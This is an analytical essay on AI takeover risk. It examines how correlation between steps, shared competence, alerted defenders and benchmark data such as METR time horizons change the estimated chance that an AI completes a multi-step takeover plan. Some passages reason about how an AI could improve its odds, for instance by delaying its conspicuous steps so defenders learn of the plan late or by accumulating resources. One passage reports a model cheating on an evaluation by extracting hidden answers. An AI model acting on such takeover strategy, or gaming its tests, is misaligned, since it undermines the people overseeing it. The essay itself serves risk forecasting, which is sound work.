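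People who expect catastrophe can commit the fallacy too. One pessimistic argument says that two dozen conditions will change once AI becomes strong enough to defeat humanity, and that developers couldn't get safety right under all of them on the first attempt. If they had an independent 95% chance of handling each of 24 conditions, they would handle them all 29% of the time. But a similar list could have been used to argue that nobody would ever build a good image generator, since it must get hands, birds, colours and composition right. Developers did build them, because learning from examples improved all these abilities together. The comparison is limited because early image generators made harmless mistakes and their developers could try again.

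Long lists don't always produce tiny answers either. In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011), Kaufman estimated the chance that a company would freeze him after death and that someone would later revive him. Each estimate assumed that nothing earlier had gone wrong. For *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012), he answered 24 such questions himself and put them to five other people. The most optimistic person's answers gave a 65% chance of success, which requires an average of about 98% per question. Kaufman's own answers gave a chance of about 1 in 1,500.

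Their largest disagreement was over whether current freezing methods preserve enough of the brain. Kaufman gave a 95% chance that they don't, after reading a neuroscientist's account of the damage, while the others gave between 0% and 60%. His other answers alone would have given odds of about 1 in 75, so he was pessimistic about much else too. The list didn't force a high or low estimate, and the group could use it to see where they disagreed.

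Kaufman's wording also guards against two of the mistakes Yudkowsky describes. He asked for the chance that a problem arises *and* prevents revival, assuming that all the earlier steps succeeded. If two questions describe the same problem, the second should get a probability near zero, because the first already covers it. A problem that has a workaround gets a low probability too. For a takeover, the equivalent question would be how likely a step is to fail and stop the whole attempt, given that nothing earlier has stopped it. Multiplying the chances of getting past each step would then give the right total, even if some steps were optional. This question is harder to answer, though, because the forecaster has to consider what the AI could do instead.

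### Whether uncertainty favours low estimates

Another defence of multiplication is that most people overestimate the risk because they multiply single best guesses and ignore their uncertainty about each one. It uses a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord developed for the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of other civilisations in such a large universe. The data came from a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, who gave probabilities for the stages of a modified version of Carlsmith's argument. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each stage, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times.

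In just over half of the runs, the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI was below 3%. In about 5% of them, it was 50% or more. Low results are common because a high answer for one stage can't make up for a low answer for another. For example, four stages at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a stage at 100% doesn't change the result. On this defence, we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and the best single estimate is 1.6%.

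The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, a kind of average that very small values pull down sharply. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 50% or 0.01%. The chance of catastrophe is then about 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives a risk of only 1%. The overall chance of catastrophe is the ordinary average, which in the survey was about 9.6%. When the computer picks the answers for each stage independently, that average should match the product of the average answers, apart from random variation. Uncertainty therefore makes low-risk worlds more common without reducing the overall chance of catastrophe.

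Picking the answers independently also combines one person's optimism about one stage with another's pessimism about the next. Multiplying each respondent's own answers gives an average of about 17.3%, nearly twice the figure from independent picking, although gaps in the survey data may explain part of the difference. The two reviewers illustrate this effect, which supports the critics' claim that ignoring correlation can make an estimate much too low.

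The survey also has a result that favours the defenders. The product of respondents' stage estimates was roughly equal to their estimates of the whole risk, but it should have been well below them if dividing an argument into stages pulled people's answers down. Respondents gave both in the same survey and may have made them match, but these respondents were able to divide the argument without lowering their answer.

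Fourteen of the respondents described themselves as at least marginally expert. They were more worried than the rest, almost entirely because of their answers on whether an AI that seeks power could disempower humanity. Non-experts gave humans about an even chance of containing such an AI, while experts gave them a one in four chance. Each respondent gave a single probability for the entire takeover attempt, so it is unclear how they thought its individual steps would affect one another.

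## How correlation between steps changes the product

If an AI succeeds at each of 20 steps in 95% of its attempts at a plan, its chance of completing the whole plan could be anywhere from 0 to 95%.

Suppose an AI makes 100 takeover attempts and tries all 20 steps in each, even after one has failed. Each step fails in five attempts, so there are 100 failures in total. If all the failures occur in the same five attempts, the other 95 succeed. If every attempt contains exactly one failure, none succeeds. If the steps are independent, some attempts contain several failures by chance, and about 36 contain none.

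### The limits on joint success

For a plan of n steps with success rates p₁ to pₙ, the limits are

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(every step succeeds) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

These are the Fréchet bounds, named after Maurice Fréchet, who proved in 1935 that they are the tightest possible when nothing is known about how the events depend on one another. The upper bound holds because a plan can't succeed more often than its least reliable step. The lower bound holds because the chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the steps' failure rates. *Marginal and dependence uncertainty* (2017) credits Rüschendorf with showing that, for any number of events with any given probabilities, some pattern of dependence reaches the lower bound.

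The range is much narrower when the steps are more reliable. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time, their failure rates add up to 20%, so the plan succeeds between 80% and 99% of the time, depending on how the steps are correlated. Assuming independence gives 82%, close to the minimum. When steps are very reliable, wrongly assuming independence can therefore make an estimate much too low but hardly ever much too high.

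In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) call the belief that analysts can ignore dependence one of the "pernicious myths" of risk assessment. When no defensible model of the dependence exists, *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) recommends bounds of this type instead of assuming independence. For the 20-step plan, though, a range from 0 to 95% is too wide to be much use as a forecast. Narrowing it requires specifying how the steps affect each other.

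Correlation coefficients are a limited guide to how much dependence changes a long plan's chance of success. With only two steps, as Ferson and colleagues explain, positive dependence puts the chance that both succeed above the product of their probabilities, and negative dependence puts it below. Two independent steps at 95% both succeed 90.25% of the time. Positive dependence can raise that to 95%, and negative dependence can lower it to 90%. But 20 steps form 190 pairs, and small effects add up. If every attempt contains exactly one failure, equally likely at any step, each step still succeeds 95% of the time, and the correlation between any two steps is only about −0.05. The plan's success rate nevertheless falls to zero, compared with 36% if the steps were independent.

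Even zero correlation between every pair of steps doesn't guarantee the 36% success rate that full independence gives. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) derives the lowest possible chance that several events all happen when any two of them are independent. For 20 steps at 95%, that minimum is 4.75%. It occurs if 95% of attempts fail at exactly one step, 0.25% fail at all 20, and the remaining 4.75% succeed. Each step then fails 5% of the time, and any two fail together 0.25% of the time, as they would under full independence. Other arrangements with the same pairwise figures can raise the success rate to as much as 47.5%.

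Positive correlation between every pair of steps can still leave a plan less likely to succeed than independence would. Suppose 1% of attempts fail at all 20 steps, 80% fail at exactly one, spread evenly across the steps, and 19% succeed. Each step then succeeds 95% of the time, and success at any one step makes success at any other slightly more likely, yet the plan succeeds about half as often as it would if the steps were independent. The example is contrived, but it means that an argument that correlation raises the product needs a stronger premise. It is enough that each step's success rate, given that all the earlier steps have succeeded, is at least as high as its rate across all attempts. The chain rule then multiplies 20 numbers that are all at least 95%, so the product is at least as high as under independence.

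### An ability shared by many steps

Planning ahead, noticing one's own mistakes and deceiving people are shared competences, meaning abilities that would each help an AI at many steps of a takeover. An AI that has completed several steps is more likely to have these abilities, and so more likely to complete the next one.

Engineers call this pattern common-cause failure, and Ferson and colleagues note that shared causes such as fires often account for more failures than random faults in individual parts. They suggest that components with the same supplier and repair history may be closer to perfect dependence than to independence. Copies of one AI model working on different steps would likewise share any weaknesses from their training.

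Suppose there is a 90% chance that an AI is capable enough to pass each step 99.5% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is much weaker and passes each step only 54.5% of the time. Its average success rate at any one step is

0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 54.5% = 95%

Given its level of ability, the steps are independent. Its chance of completing all 20 is therefore

0.9 × 0.995^20 + 0.1 × 0.545^20 ≈ 81%

Almost all of this comes from the first term. A capable system completes the plan about 90% of the time, and a weak one about five times in a million.

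The extra success comes from the later steps, where the conditional success rate is higher. The AI has a 95% chance of passing the first step. Passing it is evidence of ability, so the chance of passing the second is 96.9%. The chance is 98.0% at the third step and 99.3% by the sixth, then levels off near 99.5%. Multiplying these rates gives the same 81%. The later steps aren't easier, but most of the weak systems have already failed by then.

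A general result lies behind the example. Let p be the rate at which a system passes each step, and suppose that p varies between systems, or that a forecaster doesn't know it. Call its average m. A system with rate p completes n steps with probability p^n, so the overall chance of success is the average of p^n. For positive numbers the graph of p^n curves upwards, which means that it never falls below its tangent at m:

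p^n ≥ m^n + n × m^(n−1) × (p − m)

Now take the average of both sides. The difference p − m averages to zero, so the last term disappears, leaving

average of p^n ≥ m^n

This is a case of Jensen's inequality. For plans of two or more steps, the two sides are equal only if p doesn't vary. With two steps, the gap equals the variance of p. In the example, the chance of passing both steps is 92.1% instead of 90.25%.

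Even when the steps differ in difficulty, the plan's chance of success is still at least the product of the steps' average success rates, provided that more ability never makes any step less likely to succeed. A trait that helps at some steps and hurts at others can push the plan's chance below that product. Boldness, for instance, might help an AI seize a brief opportunity but also make it more likely to get caught.

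Even when steps depend on a shared competence, a longer plan is less likely to succeed, because a capable system still makes occasional errors. The table compares independent steps with the example above, both with an average success rate of 95% per step.

| Number of steps | Independent steps | Shared competence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 88% |
| 20 | 36% | 81% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 55% |
| 1,000 | below 0.01% | 0.6% |

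At 20 steps, the plan's success depends mainly on whether the AI is capable enough. A sceptic who accepts this structure should therefore dispute the 90% chance that it is, rather than the number of steps. If that chance were 50% and the two success rates stayed the same, the plan would succeed about 45% of the time.

The bullseye essay's point that training leaves some flaws uncorrected is a reason to doubt how widely the shared ability extends. Suppose only ten of the 20 steps draw on it, and the other ten are independent at 95%. The plan then has about a 51% chance of success. Anyone arguing for strong correlation has to identify the shared ability and explain why it would matter at the hardest steps as well as the familiar ones.

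The 90% could be the share of AI systems that are capable, or a forecaster's confidence that one particular system is. Both readings give 81% for a first attempt. They give different probabilities of success over repeated attempts, because a weak system that tries again is still weak, whereas a different system might be capable.

### Steps that differ in difficulty

Variation between steps works differently from variation between systems. Suppose everyone agrees that five steps of the plan are hard, with a 90% success rate, and the other fifteen are easier, at 99%. If the steps are independent, the plan succeeds 0.90^5 × 0.99^15, or 50.8%, of the time. The average rate is 96.75%, and 20 steps at that rate would give 51.6%, so the uneven rates slightly lower the product.

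When steps differ in difficulty, the chance of completing the chain is lower than if every step had the average success rate, because a product with a fixed average is largest when its factors are equal. Every system here faces the same five steps at 90%, and the easier steps don't fully make up for them. In the shared-competence example, by contrast, the low rates all fall on the same systems and barely affect the rest.

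Not knowing which five steps are hard also makes no difference, because the plan still contains five of them and its chance of success is still 50.8%. Uncertainty raises the chance of success above the product only when it concerns something that would make many steps easier or harder together.

The loss is small in this case because 90% and 99% are close together. A plan with nineteen certain steps and one impossible step also has an average success rate of 95% per step, but it always fails. An average therefore hides a single stage that an AI would be very unlikely to complete, which is what matters most in the sceptical essays' argument. Estimating such a stage separately avoids the problem.

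### Alerted defenders and accumulated resources

In the examples so far, 95% was how often each step succeeds across attempts at the plan. If it is instead how often each step succeeds in isolation, a real attempt may change the conditions that later steps face.

Suppose an AI succeeds at each step of a 20-step plan 95% of the time in tests against defenders who suspect nothing. In the real attempt, the tenth step alerts the defenders, and the AI's success rate falls to 80% at each of the last ten steps. Its chance of completing the plan is then 0.95^10 × 0.80^10, or about 6%. This could happen even if the tests were perfectly accurate, because they measured the AI's performance only against defenders who suspected nothing.

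The opposite claim is that power makes it easier to get more power. The person who ran the Twitter poll argues that an AI could use everything it controls to gain control of the next thing. He grants that some people oppose those who hold power, but says that more people support them. He thinks people stop gaining power mainly because they have limited lifespans and skills and can only be in one place at a time. He also doubts that the AI would be shut down if it were discovered. Many companies would have an interest in keeping it running, people would disagree about whether it was dangerous, and there might no longer be a central computer to switch off.

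The next table gives the plan's chance of success under different versions of these claims. In each version, the AI has a 95% chance of succeeding at each step until the change.

| When the change happens | Later steps fall to 80% | No change | Later steps rise to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After step 5 | 3% | 36% | 67% |
| After step 10 | 6% | 36% | 54% |
| After step 15 | 15% | 36% | 44% |

Resources gained halfway through can raise the plan's chance of success to 60% at most, because the AI must first get through ten steps without them. That figure assumes it never fails afterwards. Alerted defenders could reduce its chance to zero. The comparison favours the sceptic partly because each step starts with a 95% success rate, so the later rates can fall much further than they can rise.

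The AI also has some control over when defenders learn of its plan. If it can leave its conspicuous steps until last, so that defenders find out only after step 18, its chance of success is about 25% instead of 6%. It can't do this if the plan requires a weapons factory near the beginning.

Experiments could separate the two effects. Researchers could start an AI at step 11 of a simulated plan, with or without the money and computing power that ten successes would have brought, and against defenders who either had or hadn't seen evidence of those successes. Comparing the four combinations would show how much resources help the AI, how much suspicion hurts it, and whether resources still help once defenders are suspicious. But a simulation would be a poor guide to how governments would behave. That part of the dispute depends on how quickly they could trace the early steps to an AI, agree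 on a response and carry it out.

How much early success helps with later steps also depends on what the AI can buy. If the hardest remaining stage is slow for physical reasons, as animal tests are, early gains may do little to improve the AI's chances.

Shared competence and resistance can operate together. Suppose the capable system from the earlier example has a 99.5% chance of passing each of the first ten steps, then meets alerted defenders and has a 90% chance at each of the last ten. The plan's overall chance of success is about 33%, which is lower than the original 36%. For the two effects to cancel out, the system needs a chance of roughly 91% at each step where people are trying to stop it. The result therefore depends less on whether the steps are correlated than on how well a very capable AI performs against organised opposition.

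### Whether correlated errors make flawless runs rarer

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) claim in *Beyond pass@1* that positive correlation between errors makes long tasks fail more often than the product implies. They ran ten open-weight language models as agents on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, for a total of 23,392 runs. The shortest tasks would take a person up to five minutes, and the longest at least two hours. In the simpler of two agent set-ups, the average success rate was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on the longest.

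Their explanation is that an agent that forms a wrong idea tends to persist in it. An appendix turns this into a formula. Let each of T steps fail with probability ε, and let the failures at any two steps have a covariance of ρε². The covariance is how much more often the two fail together than they would if they were independent. If ρ is positive, the appendix states, then

P(every step succeeds) ≤ exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2)

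A two-step example refutes this. If each step has an error rate of 0.1 and the covariance between their failures is 0.01, both steps fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.01, or 2%. At least one fails with probability 10% + 10% − 2%, or 18%, so both succeed 82% of the time. That is higher than both the 81% for independent steps and the formula's maximum of 81.06%.

The appendix correctly shows that positive covariance increases the variance in the number of failed steps, but its conclusion that runs with no failures must become rarer does not follow. In the two-step case, independence gives no failures in 81% of runs, one in 18% and two in 1%. With the covariance, the figures are 82%, 16% and 2%. The average number of failures is the same, but the variance is higher because more runs have two failures and more have none.

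For longer plans, the formula can be far off. In the shared-competence example, it would cap the chance of success at about 1%, but the actual chance is 81%. Positive covariance also doesn't always raise success above the product, as in the contrived plan with a 19% success rate. For more than two steps, error rates and covariances alone don't determine how often every step succeeds.

The paper's experimental evidence is also mixed. Khanal and colleagues estimate that a long task is about four times the length of a short one, so they predict a model's success rate on long tasks by raising its short-task rate to the fourth power. For Qwen3 30B this predicts 33.0%, and the observed rate was 22.2%. They also report that Mistral Nemo succeeded on 12.1% of medium tasks, compared with the 28.6% predicted by squaring its short-task rate. But eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than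 the fourth-power calculation predicts. Mistral Small, for example, succeeded 62.6% of the time, compared with a prediction of about 30%. On medium tasks, six models fell below the square of their short-task rate, one of them only just, and four exceeded it.

Even a consistent shortfall could have more than one cause. The tasks are grouped by how long they take a person, which is a rough guide to how many actions an agent needs. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight actions, while software tasks of similar length need 15 to 25. Longer tasks may also contain harder steps. For one model, GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before it completed the first part of the task rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest. The paper interprets this as a sign of correlated errors, but it could also mean that the longest tasks are harder from the start.

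Persistence in error may still be real, and it would reduce success on many tasks, but not by making flawless runs rarer. Suppose an agent that has made no errors so far has a 5% chance of making one at each of 20 steps, and that after its first error it gets each later step wrong half the time. It still completes 36% of runs without an error, the same share as if errors never led to more errors, because the higher error rate applies only after a first error.

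Someone who didn't know this might measure the agent's failure rate at each step across all its runs. The average would be about 21%, because it includes errors that followed earlier ones, and multiplying the 20 steps' success rates would give less than 1%. That product would be far too low, even though the errors were positively correlated for exactly the reason the paper gives.

An agent can often correct a mistake and still pass the task, but one that persists in its mistakes loses many of those chances to recover. This matters for a takeover only if the AI can recover from some failures. If its first failure always ends the attempt, as the chain model assumes, a tendency to make further errors can't lower its chance of success.

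## What measurements of AI agents show about independence

If the steps of a task are independent, an agent's success rate on a chain of them should equal the product of its success rates on the separate steps. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 19 language models. For chains of 20 subtasks, the product was 41.4%, but the models succeeded in 74.4% of their runs. This appears to be evidence against independence, but at least part of the gap, and possibly all of it, comes from how the test counts a success.

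### Chains of API tasks

The researchers work for Postman, a company whose software helps programmers use APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests data or actions from another. Each of their subtasks begins with something broken. In one, a nightly download fails because an access token has expired. The error message gives the address for renewing the token, and the agent has to renew it, fetch the current reading, and report the reading's value and reference number. An AI model generated 13 simulated environments, which the researchers call worlds, and 11 of them have the full 20 subtasks. Each language model tried every subtask alone and also tried chains of subtasks, five times each. The solo attempts gave the researchers an isolated success rate for every link.

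One of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, matches the running example. It passed 94.9% of its runs on single subtasks. If the subtasks were independent, that rate would give about 35% over 20 subtasks, but the model passed 72.7% of its runs on the 20-subtask chains.

Wan and colleagues offer two explanations, and the simpler one is selective grading. A chain passes if the agent gets the final subtask and the earlier results it depends on right, so the agent can skip the rest. Half of the successful runs on 20-subtask chains used 14 tool calls or fewer, and even the expired-token subtask needs at least two. Many of these runs therefore can't have included all 20 subtasks.

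If the subtasks were independent and equally hard, a chain that needed 14 of them would succeed about 54% of the time, and one that needed only seven would succeed about 73% of the time. Seven subtasks at two calls each would also take 14 calls. Selective grading could therefore account for the whole gap, in which case the benchmark would be evidence against the assumption that every step is required, but not against independence.

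The other explanation is that an agent that succeeds at the early subtasks in a run is more likely to succeed at the later ones in the same run. The researchers multiplied the success rates separately for each model in each world, so the gap can't come from differences between easy and hard worlds, or from differences between strong and weak models, which produced the extra success in the shared-competence example. A correlation within a run could arise if, for instance, an agent works out how a world's API behaves and uses that knowledge in later subtasks. An agent given one of those subtasks alone would have to start without it.

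Shorter chains don't help decide between the explanations. At two subtasks, the observed and predicted rates are almost identical, at 84.3% and 84.4%. This match doesn't show that the steps are independent, because large deviations in individual worlds cancel out in the average. Correlation would also have little effect at that length. In the shared-competence example, it added less than two percentage points to the success rate of a two-step plan but 45 points to that of a 20-step plan.

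The failures were spread very unevenly across the worlds. The 74.4% covers 855 runs in nine worlds, and 219 of those runs failed. In 169 of the failures, the agent had put the system into the correct final state and then reported a wrong or incomplete answer. All but two of those 169 came from two worlds, where the models passed 4.2% and 17.9% of their runs. In the other seven worlds they passed about 92%, which is almost exactly their success rate on single subtasks. A chain was either nearly as easy as a single subtask or contained something that stopped almost every model, like the plan with nineteen certain steps and one impossible one. Adding subtasks therefore did not lower the success rate steadily.

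Nine worlds is a small sample, and the researchers chose them partly by their results, leaving out two of the eleven full-length worlds because no model ever passed the 20-subtask chain there. In both, the grader checks steps that the agent's instructions don't mention, so the failures may be weak evidence about the agents' abilities. Still, excluding them raises the observed success rate, which would otherwise be 60.9%. GPT-5.5's 72.7% success rate includes both worlds. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 45.5% to 90.9%, so even the lower end is above the 35% that the product predicts.

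Wan and colleagues have published all 44,362 transcripts. Someone could use them to find out which subtasks each chain needed, multiply the success rates for only those, and see whether a gap remains.

### A constant risk of failure

Most of the other evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. It gives agents more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks so it can time them. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can run. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people.

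In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, suggested that a constant hazard rate could explain METR's results. This means that an agent which has not failed so far always has the same chance of failing in the next minute of the task, where the minutes are those a person would need. If h is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

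S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

A constant hazard rate is a form of the chain model. If a task is divided into stretches of equal length, the agent has the same chance of getting through each stretch, given that it got through the earlier ones, and its chance of completing the whole task is the product of these chances. Ord pointed out that a long series of independent, necessary subtasks would produce this pattern. He took the constant hazard rate's good fit to the data as indirect evidence that tasks have this structure and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

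The formula also predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time (its 80% horizon) is 32% of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had then measured, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which is within the margin of error.

People did not fit the formula as well. They completed about half of the tasks that took around an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate they would have completed about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also warned that the curve combined people of different abilities, which would make success fall more slowly as tasks got longer even if each person had a constant hazard rate.

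### A risk that seems to fall

In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. Gus Hamilton had reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical researchers use when the risk of failure may change over time. It adds one number, k, to the formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports that Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, by a statistically significant margin. He was persuaded by this consistency across models and would not have been by the better fit alone, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

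The estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6, and the estimate for people is about 0.37. The table shows what these values imply for tasks of different lengths.

| Length of task | k = 1 | k = 0.6 (AI agents) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the 50% horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 16 times the 50% horizon | below 0.01% | 3% | 14% |

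A lower k makes success more likely on tasks longer than the horizon and less likely on shorter ones. The chain model would therefore greatly underestimate an AI's chances of carrying out a takeover plan far longer than the AI's horizon.

The same curve can describe the 20-step plan if each step counts as an equal stretch of one task. If the AI has a 95% chance of completing the first step and k is 0.6, its chance of completing a step after completing all the earlier ones is 97.4% at the second step and 99.1% at the last. It then completes the whole plan 73% of the time instead of 36%.

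The effect reverses at high reliability. An agent with a 12-hour horizon and a constant hazard rate would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about ten minutes. With k at 0.6, it would be that reliable only on tasks of about 37 seconds. An AI that waits until it is likely to complete a 20-step plan needs reliability in this range at each step, so when it acts depends on how well it performs in this range.

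Nobody knows which curve is right at high success rates. METR uses the log-logistic, which fits the data slightly better than the Weibull. The two curves give nearly the same 50% horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, but Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is one twentieth as long. If METR's curve put an agent's 99% horizon at 20 minutes, the Weibull would put it at one minute. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data, and concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't report them. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

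### Newer time horizons

Later measurements show agents handling much longer tasks, but the shape of the curve is still uncertain. According to Ord, k changed little as models improved, and their horizons grew because the hazard rate fell by the same proportion at every point in a task.

The best agents have also become too capable for METR's original tasks. In early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). When METR added a preview of Claude Mythos in May, it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

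Cheating has made the figures harder to interpret. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs. A model that cheats also skips the steps that the task's length is supposed to represent, so its success is weak evidence of how reliably it would have completed them.

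*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next update, published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand.

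The update also added more open-ended work, where models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. If a stage of a takeover plan depended on this kind of judgement, a long horizon on software tasks would be weak evidence that the AI could complete it.

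### Falling risk or a mixture of tasks

A value of k below 1 has two possible explanations. The risk of failure may fall during a run, for example because an agent that has understood the problem is less likely to go wrong later. Or the risk may stay constant during each run but differ between tasks, because some are harder than others of the same length. METR's results can't easily separate these explanations. They record whether an agent completed each task, not when it went wrong, so the falling hazard rate comes from comparing short tasks with long ones.

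A simple example shows how a mixture could produce the pattern. Suppose half of all one-hour tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has an 80% chance of completing each easy task and a 20% chance of completing each hard one. Its 50% horizon is then one hour. Suppose also that tasks of every length are split this way, and that each difficulty has the same constant hazard rate at every length. At four hours, the agent completes 0.8^4, or 41%, of the easy tasks and 0.2^4, or 0.16%, of the hard ones. Its average is 21%, almost the same as the 20% that the Weibull curve gives when k is 0.6. The average matches even though the risk never falls during any run, because almost all the four-hour successes come from easy tasks.

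Ord described this possibility in his 2025 essay, and METR's data show that tasks of similar length do differ greatly in difficulty. METR usually runs an agent six times on each task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had had an even chance of success on every one of these tasks, it would have got the same result in all six runs on only about 3% of them.

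Postman's benchmark shows the same thing. GPT-5.4-mini passed 68.5% of its runs. If it had been equally likely to pass every task, it would have passed all five runs on about 15% of tasks, but it did so on 42%.

These results show that mixing tasks must contribute to a low k, but not that it is the only cause. To find out whether risk also falls within a run, researchers would need to repeat the same long tasks many times and record where each failed run went wrong.

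If the risk of failure really falls during a run, an AI that gets through the early stages of a takeover plan has a better chance at the later ones. If the tasks are simply a mixture of easy and hard ones, the AI's chance depends on whether the plan is easy or hard for its length. For a hard plan, the chance of success shrinks as quickly as the chain model predicts. There are good reasons to think that taking over the world would be hard for its length.

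### One agent or a relay

Some people online infer that a single agent retrying a long plan would do better than a series of new agents that each carry out one part. They reason that an agent is relatively unlikely to fail once it has survived the risky early period, whereas each new agent has to survive its own.

This calculation assumes that the risk of failure falls during a run. With k at 0.6, a single agent completes a plan four times as long as its 50% horizon 20% of the time. If four agents each do a quarter of the plan, each has a 50% chance of finishing its part, so all four succeed about 6% of the time. With ten independent attempts, the single agent would succeed at least once about 90% of the time.

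If the low k comes from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, however, a relay does no worse than a single agent. With the same tasks as before, a single agent completes an easy plan 41% of the time and a hard one 0.16% of the time. A relay has the same chances, because the risk in each part doesn't depend on who carried out the previous part. The relay's 6% came from giving each part an even chance of success, as though one part could be easy and the next hard, but the four parts of a plan are either all easy or all hard.

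Retrying is also less effective in this case. Ten attempts would almost always complete an easy plan but would complete a hard one less than 2% of the time, for an average of about 51% rather than 90%. The inference therefore requires evidence that risk falls within a run, which k alone doesn't provide. Even then, a relay would lose the advantage only if the first agent couldn't pass on what it had learned.

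### Errors that follow errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) examined individual steps within a run. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn.

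Even so, Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models in this test, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The chance of success in the running example falls below one half at about the same point. The models also became less accurate as they went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount, even when the total was already wrong, so an early mistake did not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

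To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so a long history reduced their accuracy by itself. Very large models were nearly perfect. When the history contained more mistakes, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, including for the very large models.

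In these models, one mistake makes another more likely, so their errors are not independent. As with the agent that persists in its mistakes, this dependence makes recovery less likely but does not make flawless runs rarer. When the history contained no errors, the largest models had nearly the same success rate at turn 100 as at turn 1, which is roughly what a constant hazard rate would predict.

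The researchers also looked for this pattern in failed runs from more realistic tests. They judged that about 20% of failures resembled it on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site, and 48% on household tasks described in text. These figures are rough because the researchers had to decide from written notes whether an agent's earlier mistakes had caused it to go wrong.

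Reasoning models, which write out intermediate thoughts before answering, did not have the problem. When Qwen3 models used this mode, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training for correct results may make these models less likely to continue a pattern of mistakes. Another possible reason is that the software removes the models' earlier thoughts from the history, so those thoughts can't influence later turns. Deleting old turns also helped models that did not reason, but telling models to check their earlier work had mixed results. Developers can therefore partly control how strongly an agent's errors depend on one another.

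Reasoning also increased the number of additions a model could carry out in one go. DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before answering, could do only a few, but its reasoning counterpart R1 could do over 100. GPT-5 could do 2,176 and give the right total at least 80% of the time. If every addition had to be right, its success rate per step was about 99.99%.

Longer and less orderly tasks can still go badly wrong. Chen and colleagues treat independent errors as only a starting assumption. They describe a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a spiral of mistakes from which it rarely recovered. The survey concludes that if errors aren't independent, runs may split into those that go well and those that collapse, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which will happen. For a takeover,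 such a split could make complete success more common than multiplying the step probabilities would suggest. It would also make some failures spectacular and easy to notice.

### Tests without an opponent

None of these tests includes anyone trying to stop the agent. Ord noted that METR's original tasks involved no interaction with other agents and placed few limits on resources. The tasks also had clear goals that a computer could check, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. In Sinha's tests, the models only had to add numbers.

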